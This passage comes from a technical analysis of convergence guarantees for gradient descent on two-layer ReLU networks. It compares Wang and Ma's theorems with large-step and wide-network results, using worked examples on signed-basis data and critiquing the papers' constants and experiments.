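A guarantee of this size could mean that the analysis is loose or that the schedule really is slow. On the signed-basis data we can separate the two. In a very wide network with half of its output weights positive and a very small κ, all the neurons move in the same way apart from their signs. Two numbers then describe the whole network:

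- A, the square root of the sum of the squared output weights;
- B, the square root of the sum of the squared input weights.

When n = 32, every margin equals AB/8. Each step increases A by η_t q B/8 and B by η_t q A/8, where q is the common slope of the loss. After the first step, A = 1 and B = 0.022. The table compares the resulting loss with the theorem's bound, using the corrected V and c = 0.05.

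| Steps | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6918 | 0.6918 |
| 10⁶ | 0.6913 | 0.6877 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.689 | 0.666 |
| 10¹²¹ | 0.682 | 0.50 |
| 10²⁰⁶ | 0.676 | 0.022 |

A computer taking 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would not yet have reached the third row. The schedule is therefore extremely slow on these data, regardless of any looseness in the proof. In the last row, the loss reaches log 2/32, the threshold for the last phase.

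The 1/t in the learning rate causes this delay. To reach the threshold, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t has to grow to about 475. Since the sum grows like log t, this takes about e⁴⁷⁵ steps. If the learning rate stays at its first value of 0.35, the same network reaches the threshold in fewer than 300 steps, but Theorem 5.2 does not cover that choice.

The looseness of the proof explains the remaining gap between 10²⁰⁶ steps and a number with tens of thousands of digits. When the steps are short, the actual loss behaves locally like a power of t with exponent c‖∇L‖²/L². This exponent starts at 0.0004, about eight times the guaranteed one. The curvature correction, which is negligible for such short steps, accounts for a factor of two, and the rounded constants in V account for a factor of about four. The local exponent later rises to 0.0034 at a loss of 0.5 and 0.026 at a loss of 0.1, while the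 guaranteed exponent stays fixed.

The guarantee therefore shows that gradient descent with this schedule cannot stall at a positive loss, but not how long training will take or whether one learning rate is better than another. It also does not show that the loss follows a power law, since the local exponent on these data changes by a factor of more than 60 before the loss reaches 0.1.

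## Whether the polynomial rate is a real limit

Theorem 5.2 bounds the loss from above, so it doesn't rule out faster training. The polynomial rate might come from gradient descent itself, from the learning rate schedule or from the inequalities in the proof. Wang and Ma also prove an exponential rate for the same network when only the input weights change, which could suggest that training both layers is inherently slower. We can test this on the signed-basis data, where we can calculate the loss under each schedule.

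### How the last phase reaches any power of t

In the last phase the learning rate is c′/L^(1 − 1/(2r)), and Wang and Ma derive the rate from a theorem of Lyu and Li, which they restate as Lemma C.16. The theorem measures training time by the sum of the learning rates since step T₀,

T(t) = η_(T₀) + … + η_(t−1).

If the loss at step T₀ is below ℓ(0)/n and the learning rates are not too large, the loss is of order 1/(T log T).

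A rough calculation makes this plausible. A small step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², so the loss falls by about ‖∇L‖² per unit of T. Late in training, ‖∇L‖² is of order L² log(1/L). The logarithm appears because ‖θ‖² grows in proportion to the margins. Therefore 1/L grows at a rate of order log(1/L), so it is of order T log T.

With a constant learning rate, T is proportional to t and the loss is of order 1/(t log t). A learning rate that rises as the loss falls makes T grow faster than t, and the proof derives a rate from this by induction. It assumes that L is at most Q/s^r at every step s up to t, for some constant Q. Then η_s is at least a multiple of s^(r − 1/2), so the sum T is at least a multiple of t^(r + 1/2), and the lemma bounds the next loss by a constant divided by t^(r + 1/2). This bound falls faster than Q/(t + 1)^r by a factor of order √t, so for large enough t the next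 loss is at most Q/(t + 1)^r, whatever the constants.

Because of the spare factor, the theorem's rate is too slow. If L is of order 1/T, each step increases T by order T^(1 − 1/(2r)), so T grows like t^(2r). The loss then falls at least as fast as t^(−2r), up to logarithmic factors. Choosing r = 1 therefore gives a rate of about 1/t² instead of 1/t.

The lemma also allows rates faster than polynomial. It requires the learning rate to stay below 1/L by a factor of some power of log(1/L), and the schedule c′/(L log^k(1/L)) meets this condition if k is large enough. Log T then grows like t^(1/k), and the loss falls roughly like exp(−t^(1/k)), which is faster than any power of t. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, raising the learning rate according to the current loss. The loss fell exponentially and was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 passes through the data.

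Lyu and Li prove their gradient descent result only for networks whose output has continuous second derivatives, which they note excludes ReLU networks. Wang and Ma still state the lemma for their ReLU network, and the sorting of the neurons justifies this. After the first step, the outputs on the training examples are those of two linear networks, which are polynomials in the weights and so have continuous second derivatives. Later steps preserve this, whatever their length.

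The constant hidden in O(1/t^r) is harder to justify. Since the bound Q/t^r has to hold at step T₀, Q must be at least T₀^r L(θ(T₀)). The proof only guarantees that this loss is about 1/n, so the Q it gives is at least about T₀^r/n. For the signed-basis data with n = 32 and r = 1, T₀^r/n has tens of thousands of digits.

### An exponential rate with frozen output weights

Theorem 5.3 keeps the same data, loss function and initialisation, but the output weights stay at ±1/√m and gradient descent changes only the input weights. After the first step, the learning rate is c/L with c at most 1/2. The bound, with the same failure probability as before, is

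L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − Vc/2)^(t−1) L(θ(1)).

The factor 1/t is unnecessary here because the curvature no longer depends on the size of the weights. The gradient of f(x_i) in the input weights has squared length at most Σ_k a_k² = 1. As long as no neuron switches on or off, f(x_i) is also linear in the input weights, so its second derivatives are zero. The gradient of the loss therefore has length at most L, and the curvature is at most L. Wang and Ma allow for the loss to double within a step, so the curvature along the step is at most 2L and η_t H_t is at most 2c ≤ 1. The step therefore lowers the loss by at least (η_t/2) V L², which is a fraction Vc/2 of the loss.

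The gradient lower bound still holds when the output weights are frozen, because its proof used only the derivatives with respect to the input weights. For the signed-basis data with n = 32, a very wide network and the corrected V of 1/512, each step with c = 1/2 reduces the logistic loss by at least 1/2,048 of its current value. This guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 after about 8,700 steps and 0.0001 after about 18,100. The actual loss reaches these levels after about 640 and 1,230 steps, so the bound overestimates the number of steps by a factor of about 14.

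Freezing the output weights also makes the problem much simpler than general neural network training. After the first step, the output on every positive example is w₊ · x_i, where w₊ is the sum of the input weight vectors in K₊ divided by √m. A corresponding vector w₋ gives the outputs on negative examples. The loss is therefore convex in the weights, and gradient descent fits two logistic regressions. They share a learning rate, but the steps of each are scaled by the fraction of neurons with the matching sign.

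An exponential rate was already known for logistic regression with this kind of learning rate. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace it to work by Ji and Telgarsky in 2021. For the exponential loss, inputs of length at most 1 and a learning rate η/L with η ≤ 1, the loss is at most a constant times exp(−γ²ηt), where γ is the largest margin that a linear classifier of length 1 achieves on every example. For the frozen network on the signed-basis data with d = 16, γ is 1/8, measured in the space of all the network's input weights. The result then gives a decay of exp(−ct/64), which is also the actual speed for the exponential loss.

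Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove a result close to Theorem 5.3 for their network with a smooth activation function. With the learning rate η/L, each step multiplies the exponential loss by at most 1 − ημ²/2, where μ is the constant in their bound ‖∇L‖ ≥ μL. Their permitted η shrinks in proportion to μ², because they use the gradient's largest possible length when they estimate the effect of curvature. Each step is therefore guaranteed to remove a fraction of the loss of order μ⁴. Wang and Ma use the actual gradient in that estimate, so their c does not shrink with V and the guaranteed fraction is of order V, which corresponds to μ².

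### Training both layers on the signed-basis data

If both layers change, the lengths A and B of the vectors of all output weights and all input weights still describe a very wide network on the signed-basis data, as in the calculation of actual speed above. For general d, every margin equals AB/(2√d). The exponential loss simplifies the calculation, because its slope has the same magnitude as the loss. A step with learning rate η then

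- raises A by sB,
- raises B by sA,

with s = ηL/(2√d). Multiplying the new values gives

(A + sB)(B + sA) = AB + s(A² + B²) + s²AB.

Since A² + B² = ‖θ‖², the margin rises by

ηL‖θ‖²/(4d) + s² × (old margin).

The last term is positive and very small for short steps.

With the learning rate c/(‖θ‖²L), both ‖θ‖² and L cancel in the main term. At every step, the margin rises by at least c/(4d) and the loss is multiplied by at most e^(−c/(4d)), so the loss falls exponentially with both layers training. The frozen network, with A fixed at 1, matches this guaranteed rate under the learning rate c/L, since its margin rises by exactly c/(4d) per step.

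This result shows where the proof of Theorem 5.2 loses the exponential rate. On these data the squared gradient is ‖θ‖²L²/(4d), so it grows with the weights just as the curvature bound does. Larger weights therefore make each step shorter but the slope steeper, and the two effects cancel. Wang and Ma fully account for the growing curvature but replace the squared gradient with the lower bound V L², which does not grow with the weights, so the progress they can guarantee per step shrinks as the bound on the weights rises.

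The cancellation probably extends to other data. Suppose inputs have length 1 and any two in the same class have an inner product of at least γ₀ > 0. After the first step, gradient descent changes each b_k only by adding positive multiples of inputs from the one class on which the neuron is active. For each x_i in that class, b_k · x_i then grows by at least γ₀ times the length of the total change in b_k. The slope of the loss in a_k, relative to the loss of the class, grows with ‖b_k‖ in the same way. A complete proof would also have to show that neither class's weights become much smaller than the other's.

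With the learning rate c/(tL), s equals c/(2√d t). Each step multiplies A + B by 1 + s and A − B by 1 − s, so A + B grows like t^(c/(2√d)) and the margin grows like t^(c/√d). For d = 16 and c = 0.05, the exponent of the margin is 0.0125, and doubling the margin takes about 2⁸⁰ times as many steps. The loss is e^(−margin), so it eventually falls faster than any inverse power of t. Even the middle phase's schedule therefore does not produce a true polynomial rate here, although the difference would take too many steps to observe in practice.

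The table compares the schedules after a first step with η₀ = 0.35, using the exponential loss, d = 16, a very wide network and a very small κ.

| Layers trained | Learning rate after the first step | Further steps to a loss of 0.01 | Further steps to a loss of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights only | 0.05/L | 5,890 | 11,780 |
| Both | 0.05/(‖θ‖²L) | 5,890 | 11,780 |
| Both | 0.05/(tL) | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
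| Both | 0.35, constant | 375 | 14,300 |
| Both | 0.05/L | 394 | 450 |

A constant learning rate does give a polynomial rate. Squaring the target loss multiplies the number of steps by almost 40, because the gradient shrinks with the loss and the learning rate doesn't grow to compensate.

In the last row the margin grows exponentially, so training both layers is much faster than training the input weights alone at the same learning rate. The curvature argument cannot justify this schedule, because with c = 0.05 the bound of Lemma C.14 allows η_t times the curvature to exceed 1 once ‖θ‖² passes 19, and ‖θ‖² is about 74 when the loss reaches 0.01. The loss keeps falling anyway, since no step, however long, can reduce a margin once the neurons are sorted.

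### One long step is enough

If no step can do harm after the sorting, a single very long one should be able to finish the task. Let the second step have learning rate η. It changes b_k · x_i by at least (η/n) |a_k| q_i ‖x_i‖² in the right direction, because every other example of the class pushes the same way or not at all. The output weights do not shrink, so after this step

y_i f(x_i) ≥ (η/n) q_i ‖x_i‖² Σ_k a_k²,

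where the sum runs over the neurons whose output weight has the sign of y_i. In a wide network this sum is about 1/2. For inputs of length 1, the margin is therefore at least about η q_i/(2n).

After the first step, q_i is still close to its starting value, which is 1 for the exponential loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss. A second step of size about 2n log(1/ε) therefore brings the exponential loss to ε or below, and one of size about 4n log(1/ε) does so for the logistic loss. For n = 32 and a target of 0.01, these step sizes are 295 and 589. On the signed-basis data, the step of size 295 reduces the exponential loss to about 0.000007, because the output weights also grow.

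This argument uses only the sorting and the signs of the inner products, so it covers every data set with inputs of length 1 that satisfies the assumption of Theorem 5.2. It does not need the gradient lower bound or a limit on the curvature. For these data sets, gradient descent on both layers is not limited to a polynomial rate, and the slow rate in the theorem comes from the theorem's schedule and bounds.

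On the signed-basis data, one step is enough to bring the margins to log(1/ε), provided that step has length 2n log(1/ε) and the initial input weights are small enough. With κ = 0.002 and a first step of 295, an output weight typically changes by only about 2%, so the output weights keep their signs. Wang and Ma exclude this choice by requiring η₀ to be at most 1/(2√2).

Such a crude method succeeds because, under the data assumption, the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, already separates the classes. A gradient step from near-zero input weights moves each neuron's weights along a similar sum, taken over the examples on which that neuron is active. After that, the weights only need to grow in roughly the same directions. The theorem is therefore a weak test of how well gradient descent works on a non-convex loss.

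### Large steps when examples conflict

Long steps are riskier when two examples of the same class have a negative inner product. Take two inputs, both with label +1,

x_1 = (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and x_2 = (γ, −√(1 − γ²)/2), with 0 < γ < 0.1.

The vector (1, 0) classifies both x_1 and x_2 correctly with margin γ, but their inner product is close to −1/2. If logistic regression starts from w = 0 with the exponential loss and learning rate η/L, the first step moves w to η(x_1 + x_2)/2, which gives x_2 a margin of η(γ² − (1 − γ²)/8). This margin is negative, and the loss rises if η is above about 6.1.

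Requiring that the loss never rise therefore limits η, which limits the speed of training. Each step changes w by at most η, so after t steps no margin exceeds ηt, and the loss is at least e^(−6.1t). Monotone training on these data therefore can't be faster than exponential, for any c or η.

Zhang and colleagues state a lower bound of this form in their Theorem 2.2, but the data set given there does not support it. They set the second coordinate of x_2 to −√(1 − γ²), without the division by 2. This makes the two inputs mirror images, so gradient descent from zero stays on the first axis. Every step raises both margins equally, so one step with a large η can make the loss as small as desired without increasing it. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the unequal pair for a related lower bound in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*.

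The main result of Zhang and colleagues allows the loss L to rise temporarily. It applies to logistic regression on any linearly separable data with margin γ and inputs of length at most 1, starting from w = 0. With a learning rate of about η/L, the average of the weight vectors has a loss of at most exp(−γ²η/4) after 1/γ² steps. Since η can be arbitrarily large, the number of steps does not depend on the target loss.

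The reason is easiest to see for the exponential loss, where the learning rate η/L amounts to gradient descent on log L with a constant step η. For a linear classifier, log L is convex and its gradient never exceeds 1 in length. The standard analysis of such functions compares training with any fixed vector u. If w̄ is the average of the first t weight vectors, then

log L(w̄) ≤ log L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt) + η/2.

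Let u point along the best classifier and have length γηt. Its margins are at least γ²ηt, and the right-hand side is at most −(η/2)(γ²t − 1). This bound is negative once t exceeds 1/γ², and a larger η then makes it more negative. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different comparison in their proof and get the same threshold.

They also show that no method that combines past gradients can do much better on all data. For γ < 1/6 and n > 16 examples, there is a data set with margin γ that any such method needs at least min(log n/(8 log 2), 1/(30γ²)) steps to separate. The order 1/γ² is therefore optimal if n may be exponentially large in 1/γ². The perceptron, a method from around 1960 that corrects one misclassified example at a time, also needs at most on the order of 1/γ² corrections.

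Zhang and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones for logistic regression. The last column below uses γ = 1/4, the margin of the signed-basis data with d = 16, and a target of ε = 0.0001, ignoring leading constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learning rate | Order of steps to reach loss ε | For γ = 1/4 and ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1/(γ²ε) | 160,000 |
| Large, constant | 1/(γ²√ε), for ε below order 1/n | 1,600 |
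| Small η, divided by the loss | log(1/ε)/γ² | 147 |
| Large η, divided by the loss | 1/γ² | 16 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, but convergence ranges from polynomial to exponential to complete in a fixed number of steps. The 16 steps in the last row allow for conflicts between examples. The signed-basis data has no such conflicts, so one step would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer network with fixed output weights and a leaky ReLU whose smaller slope is α > 0. After 1/(αγ²) steps, the lowest loss reached so far is at most exp(−α²γ²η/4). The number of steps tends to infinity as α approaches zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the plain ReLU.

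Cai and colleagues analyse a constant learning rate η instead. Their two-layer network has fixed output weights and a smooth activation function whose slope stays between α and 1, and the data must again be linearly separable. Early in training, the logistic loss may oscillate while its average falls. Once the loss drops below a threshold of order 1/η, it decreases at every step and is at most 2/(α²γ²η) divided by the number of steps since then. A larger η lengthens the early phase but speeds up the later one. With T steps in total, setting η proportional to T balances these effects and gives a final loss of order 1/T².

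They prove that this acceleration requires some oscillation. On the two conflicting inputs above, if the learning rate is constant and the loss never rises, the loss after t steps is at least c₀/t, where c₀ does not depend on the learning rate. As in the calculation for logistic regression, monotone training limits the learning rate, so each step can lower the loss L by at most order L². A polynomial rate is therefore a real limit in this case, but only for a constant learning rate and monotone training.

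The guarantee of Cai and colleagues involves large constants, though much smaller ones than Theorem 5.2. For the signed-basis data with n = 32 and their leaky version of the softplus function (a smooth relative of the ReLU), their guarantee applies from about 8 × 10⁸ steps, starting from zero weights, and at that point it ensures a loss of about 10⁻⁸.

Their experiments suggest that the benefit does not depend on separable data. They trained a 20-neuron network on the four corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, a dataset that no linear classifier can separate. After the oscillations ended, larger learning rates still led to lower losses. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* had earlier reported that dividing the step by the size of the gradient sped up training on synthetic data, including for ReLU networks with several layers.

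None of these large-step theorems covers training both layers, and the convexity argument does not extend to it directly. On the signed-basis data with the exponential loss, log L equals −AB/(2√d), which is not convex in A and B. Its gradient has length ‖θ‖/(2√d), which grows without limit. Large steps are safe for both layers in Wang and Ma's setting only because every example moves every neuron in a consistent direction.

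## What can be proved when the classes are not separated

Theorem 5.2 requires every pair of inputs to have an inner product of the right sign, and a loss that keeps decreasing as the margins grow. The same paper contains two theorems about the start of training that relax these conditions. Theorem 4.2 replaces the loss with squared error but keeps the condition on the data. Theorem 4.6 covers several classes that need not be separable, and training on random batches of examples. Both use a constant learning rate η of at most 0.01. They guarantee that the loss falls by a fixed amount within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, but not that it tends to zero.

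### Squared error on separated data

The squared loss of example i is (f(x_i) − y_i)²/2. Since the outputs start near zero, the training loss starts near 0.5. For η = 0.01, Wang and Ma guarantee that after 44 steps it has fallen by at least

0.193 (γ₁ − γ₂ √(8 log(n²/δ)/m)) − 0.0111.

Here γ₂ is the sum of x_i · x_j over all pairs in the same class, divided by n². γ₁ is the same sum with each term multiplied by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The width must be at least 144 log(2n²/δ), which is 1,762 neurons for n = 32 and δ = 0.01.

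Both constants are at most 1/2, and equal 1/2 when each class consists of copies of one input of length 1. For a very wide network, the guaranteed drop is then 0.085, and the actual drop is about 0.101. If the inputs in a class are orthogonal, as in the signed-basis data, both constants equal 1/n. For n = 18 or more, the formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With n = 32, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.493 in 44 steps. The drop is therefore "fixed" only for data on which γ₁ does not shrink as n grows.

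The 0.0111 allows for the first step, which crosses kinks in the loss and so might increase it. This allowance is unnecessary. After the first step, every margin is positive and below 1, so the loss is below 0.5. The initial loss was at least 0.5 − 2κ, and the theorem requires κ to be at most 0.000005, so the first step can raise the loss by at most 0.00001.

The factor 1 − θ/π in γ₁ comes from the miscount of neurons in the mixed groups and should be 1/2. The corollary still holds after this correction, at least for a wide network with equally many output weights of each sign, because the proof also overestimates how fast the outputs grow. With both corrections, the guaranteed drop is about 0.188 γ₂, which is never less than the printed formula gives.

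### Why the argument stops at outputs of size 1

With squared error, the sorting argument fails once an example's margin passes 1, because that example then pushes the neurons the wrong way. The proof therefore has to show that no output reaches 1 too soon. Wang and Ma allow the error on each example to be as large as 2, so the weights could grow by 2% per step. This bound keeps the outputs below 1 for log 6/(4η) steps, which gives the figure of 44 steps. But after the first step the error is at most 1 and each neuron is active on only half of the examples, so the weights grow by at most 0.5% per step. With this slower growth, the argument holds for more than 200 steps.

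It cannot continue indefinitely, because some data sets that satisfy the assumption have no solution with zero squared error. One such data set has inputs e_1 and e_1/2 with label +1, and their negatives with label −1. The network has no bias, so halving an input halves the output, and f cannot equal 1 on both positive examples. The squared error is smallest when f is 1.2 on e_1 and 0.6 on e_1/2, which leaves a training loss of 0.05. To reach this minimum, the output on e_1 has to pass 1. An exponential-type loss avoids this problem, because large weights make both margins large.

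Even with inputs of length 1, a sorted network computes a single linear function w · x on each class. Zero squared error requires w · x_i to equal the label for every example in the class, which is usually impossible if the class has more than d examples. To fit such a class, the neurons would have to switch on and off again.

### One-hot labels and a bias

For C classes, Theorem 4.6 gives the network C outputs and adds a bias c_k to each neuron:

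f_α(x) = Σ_k a_(k,α) max(0, b_k · x + c_k), for α = 1, …, C.

The label is a one-hot vector, with 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends only on the inner product of this vector with the outputs, which is the output for the correct class. Every output weight starts at +1/√m, and every bias starts slightly above zero.

These choices remove the conflicts between classes. No label entry is negative and no output weight starts negative, so there are no false-living or false-dead neurons. A step of gradient descent adds positive multiples of the active inputs x_j to b_k and the same multiples of 1 to c_k. Each active example therefore changes b_k · x_i + c_k by a positive multiple of

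x_i · x_j + 1.

The bias acts as an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so it adds 1 to the inner product x_i · x_j. For inputs of length at most 1, the sum is positive unless x_i and x_j are opposite and both have length 1. Theorem 4.6 therefore assumes only that x_i · x_j ≥ s for every pair, for some s > −1. Wang and Ma point out that shrinking all the inputs slightly ensures this. The signed-basis data violate the assumption, but satisfy it with s = −1/4 if we halve every input.

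One step then makes every neuron active on every training example, and the neurons stay active in later steps, so on the training inputs the network is a linear function of x plus a constant. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result. For a class of well-behaved input distributions, training a simple linear model on the inputs can mimic the early training of a two-layer network.

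The width in Theorem 4.6 does not depend on the number of examples, and six neurons are enough for the corollary with explicit constants. The failure probability includes a term m × 0.17^B, where B is the batch size, to account for neurons that are inactive on the whole first batch and so miss the first update. A neuron is inactive on a given input of length 1 with probability about 0.16. The proof raises this to the power B, which wrongly treats inactivity on different examples as independent, even though it depends on the same weights. If all the inputs were identical, about 16% of the neurons would be inactive on every example, whatever the batch size, and would never be updated. Starting each bias at 2κ/√m would fix this, since almost every neuron would then be active on every input at the start.

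In an appendix, Wang and Ma use a related idea when the loss is an average over a Gaussian distribution. There n is infinite, so a width of order log(n/δ) would be infinite too. A student network with m neurons is trained to match a teacher with M neurons, and all the output weights are fixed at 1. Neither network can produce a negative output, so while the student's weights are small, making them larger lowers the loss. With an initial scale κ below 1, they prove that the loss drops by an amount of order (1 − κ)³d³/M³ + κ(1 − κ)d²/M² within a number of steps of order m/κ. This guaranteed drop stays above a fixed level only if M is not much larger than the input dimension d.

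### What the loss leaves out

Theorem 4.6 does not require the classes to be separated because its loss depends only on the output for the correct class. A network can lower this loss by raising all its outputs on all inputs, without distinguishing between the classes.

This happens on the signed-basis data with halved inputs. The updates to each b_k from e_j/2 and −e_j/2 almost cancel, while their updates to the bias add up. The logistic loss of a wide network falls from 0.693 to about 0.614 in 34 steps at η = 0.01, but its two outputs remain almost equal on every input.

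With an exponential-type loss, the training loss even tends to zero for arbitrary labels. After the first step, each step of full gradient descent raises the correct output on every example by at least η(1 + s) times the average slope of the loss. If the loss stayed above some positive level, the average slope would also stay bounded away from zero, so the outputs would grow without limit and the loss would tend to zero, a contradiction. The argument works even if the data contain the same image twice with different labels. Wang and Ma stop when an output reaches 1 because their assumption on the loss bounds its slope only up to that point. Limiting the assumption in this way lets them include the hinge loss, whose slope is zero beyond 1.

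Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, compares the correct output with the others. It equals log C whenever all the outputs are equal, however large they are. It doesn't satisfy the assumption of Theorem 4.6, although the paper's abstract lists cross-entropy among the losses covered.

### The guaranteed drop of 0.263

The corollary to Theorem 4.6 states that for η = 0.01 and non-negative inner products, the loss falls by at least 0.2625 in 34 steps. The proof obtains this number from

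33η (g² − 0.11) − 2.46η,

where g is the smallest slope of the loss, in absolute value, for outputs between 0 and 1. The corollary states g = 1/2, but the proof in the appendix uses g = 0.99. The table shows the result for other values of g.

| Loss | g | Drop from the proof's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Value used in the proof | 0.99 | 0.263 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.269 |
| Value stated in the corollary | 0.5 | 0.022 |
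| Exponential | 0.37 | none |
| Logistic | 0.27 | none |

For the logistic loss, a drop of 0.263 is impossible under these conditions. The loss starts with slope 1/2, and the gradient of the correct output has squared length at most about 2, so the squared gradient of the loss starts at no more than about 1/2. The 34 steps of size 0.01 add up to 0.34, so the loss can fall by at most about 0.17. Accounting for the growth of the weights and the decline of the slope lowers this limit to about 0.16. A similar calculation gives a lower bound on the drop of about 0.065. Theorem 4.6 therefore still guarantees a fixed drop for the logistic loss, but a smaller one than the corollary states.

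### The experiments of 2022

Wang and Ma compared the corollary with training on real images. They took the first 1,000 images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and the first 1,000 of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), scaled each image to length 1 and trained two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss. They report one value per setting, without error bars. Over 34 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell by the following amounts.

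| Width | Drop on MNIST | Drop on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.389 | 0.345 |
| 200 | 0.478 | 0.534 |
| 500 | 0.597 | 0.611 |
| 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.653 |

They also trained networks of width 200 with smaller learning rates, for correspondingly more steps.

| Learning rate | Steps | Drop on MNIST | Drop on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 0.478 | 0.489 |
| 0.005 | 69 | 0.498 | 0.534 |
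| 0.002 | 173 | 0.495 | 0.543 |
| 0.001 | 346 | 0.492 | 0.537 |

The drop barely depends on the learning rate, as expected when the steps are short and the product of the learning rate and the number of steps stays near 0.34. The two tables give different values for CIFAR-10 at width 200 and learning rate 0.01, 0.534 and 0.489. The conference version by Wang and Ma contains the same discrepancy.

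All the observed drops exceed 0.263, and Wang and Ma call their bound "relatively tight". But every drop is also more than twice the limit of 0.16 for the logistic loss, so the runs cannot have followed the theorem's set-up exactly. If the loss started at log 2, a drop of 0.653 would require an average output of at least 3.2 for the correct class, whereas in the proof all outputs stay below 1 during these steps. The effect of the width is also unexpected, because the drop should hardly change with the width in the theorem's set-up. There, all neurons start with the same output weights and with input weights close to zero, and then receive nearly identical updates. A larger initial scale or a larger effective learning rate could produce such drops, but Wang and Ma mention neither in their description of the runs.

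These experiments cover only the early phase. They use a constant learning rate, stop after at most 346 steps and train on a loss that omits the wrong classes. Wang and Ma report no run with the learning rate c/(tL) or with the schedule of the last phase, so their experiments do not test the polynomial rate of Theorem 5.2.

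## Other proofs that two-layer networks reach zero training loss

Wang and Ma use a condition on the data to determine which neurons are active on which examples. Other proofs assume a network so wide that this activation pattern hardly changes, or start once the loss is small, when the pattern matters less. Still others analyse gradient flow, where infinitely small steps preserve a relation between the two layers. These choices determine which losses and data a proof covers.

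### Very wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved an exponential rate for squared error. In their network the output weights stay at ±1/√m, the inputs have length 1, and every coordinate of b_k starts as a standard normal variable. Under gradient flow, the outputs u_i = f(x_i) then satisfy

du_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij (y_j − u_j),

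where H_ij is x_i · x_j times the fraction of neurons active on both examples. H is the part of the Gram matrix that comes from the input weights. As long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the total squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

At the start, H is close to its average over random weights, H^∞, whose entries are x_i · x_j (π − θ)/(2π) for inputs at angle θ. The constant λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H^∞, and it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Since H depends on the weights only through the activation pattern, it remains to show that few neurons switch on or off. The proof links three facts:

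- If H keeps its eigenvalue bound, the error decays exponentially. The gradient of each neuron contains a factor 1/√m, so no neuron ever travels further than √n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ₀).
- A neuron that travels at most R can switch on or off for x_i only if |b_k(0) · x_i| was below R, which has probability at most 0.8R.
- If R is at most of order δλ₀/n², where δ is the failure probability, so few neurons switch that H keeps its eigenvalue bound.

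The proof works if the distance in the first line is less than the R in the last, which requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). The outputs can still change by an amount that doesn't shrink as m grows, because m neurons each move by order 1/√m and enter the output with weight 1/√m. With learning rate η of order λ₀/n², gradient descent multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2 at each step. Du and colleagues prove the same exponential rate for gradient flow on both layers, at a width larger by a logarithmic factor.

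On the signed-basis data, H^∞ is half the identity matrix, because no neuron is active on both e_j and −e_j and all other pairs are orthogonal. So λ₀ = 1/2, even though the inputs come in parallel pairs. With n = 32 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a width of 1.7 × 10¹⁶, up to an unspecified constant factor. At that width, each neuron starts with length about 4 and moves by at most about 10⁻⁶.

Far fewer neurons would probably be enough. If the errors start near 1 and the activation pattern holds, each input weight moves by about 2/√m in total. At 10,000 neurons this is 0.02, which would change fewer than 1% of the entries in the pattern. In Du and colleagues' experiments on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their pattern entries changed, and their weights moved less.

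In the wide-network proof, Du and colleagues start with long input weights so that training cannot overturn the initial pattern. In Theorem 5.2, Wang and Ma start with short ones so that the first step can overturn it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* restates the wide-network proof's width condition for initial input weights with a general standard deviation s, requiring m to be at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴s²δ³). Wang and Ma's initialisation has s² = κ²/(md), so m cancels and the condition becomes a lower limit on κ of order n³√d/(λ₀²δ^(3/2)). This limit is far above the values of κ that Theorem 5.2 allows, so the wide-network proof does not cover their initialisation at any width.

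With a frozen pattern, the labels can be arbitrary. The main drawback is the dependence on λ₀, which is small when two inputs nearly coincide. For two inputs at a small angle θ, λ₀ is about θ/(2π), so halving the angle multiplies the required width by 16. The proof has to cover the case where such inputs have different labels, whereas in Wang and Ma's theorem nearly equal inputs have the same label, so fitting one helps fit the other.

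Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extend the approach to networks of any depth and to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. They assume only that every two inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, and they require a width polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of this distance. They prove that the loss surface is almost convex in a region around the random starting point that contains the whole training path, and they obtain an exponential rate for squared error. They concede that the polynomials are large and may not apply directly in practice, and attribute most of their size to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink.

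For classification, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the network classifies all the training examples correctly after polynomially many steps, which is weaker than proving that the loss tends to zero.

### Why logistic loss outgrows a fixed width

Unlike squared error, logistic loss cannot reach zero at finite weights. If each neuron moves by at most R and the output weights are ±1/√m, each output changes by at most R√m. At a fixed width, the logistic loss therefore cannot approach zero while the neurons stay within R of their starting points.

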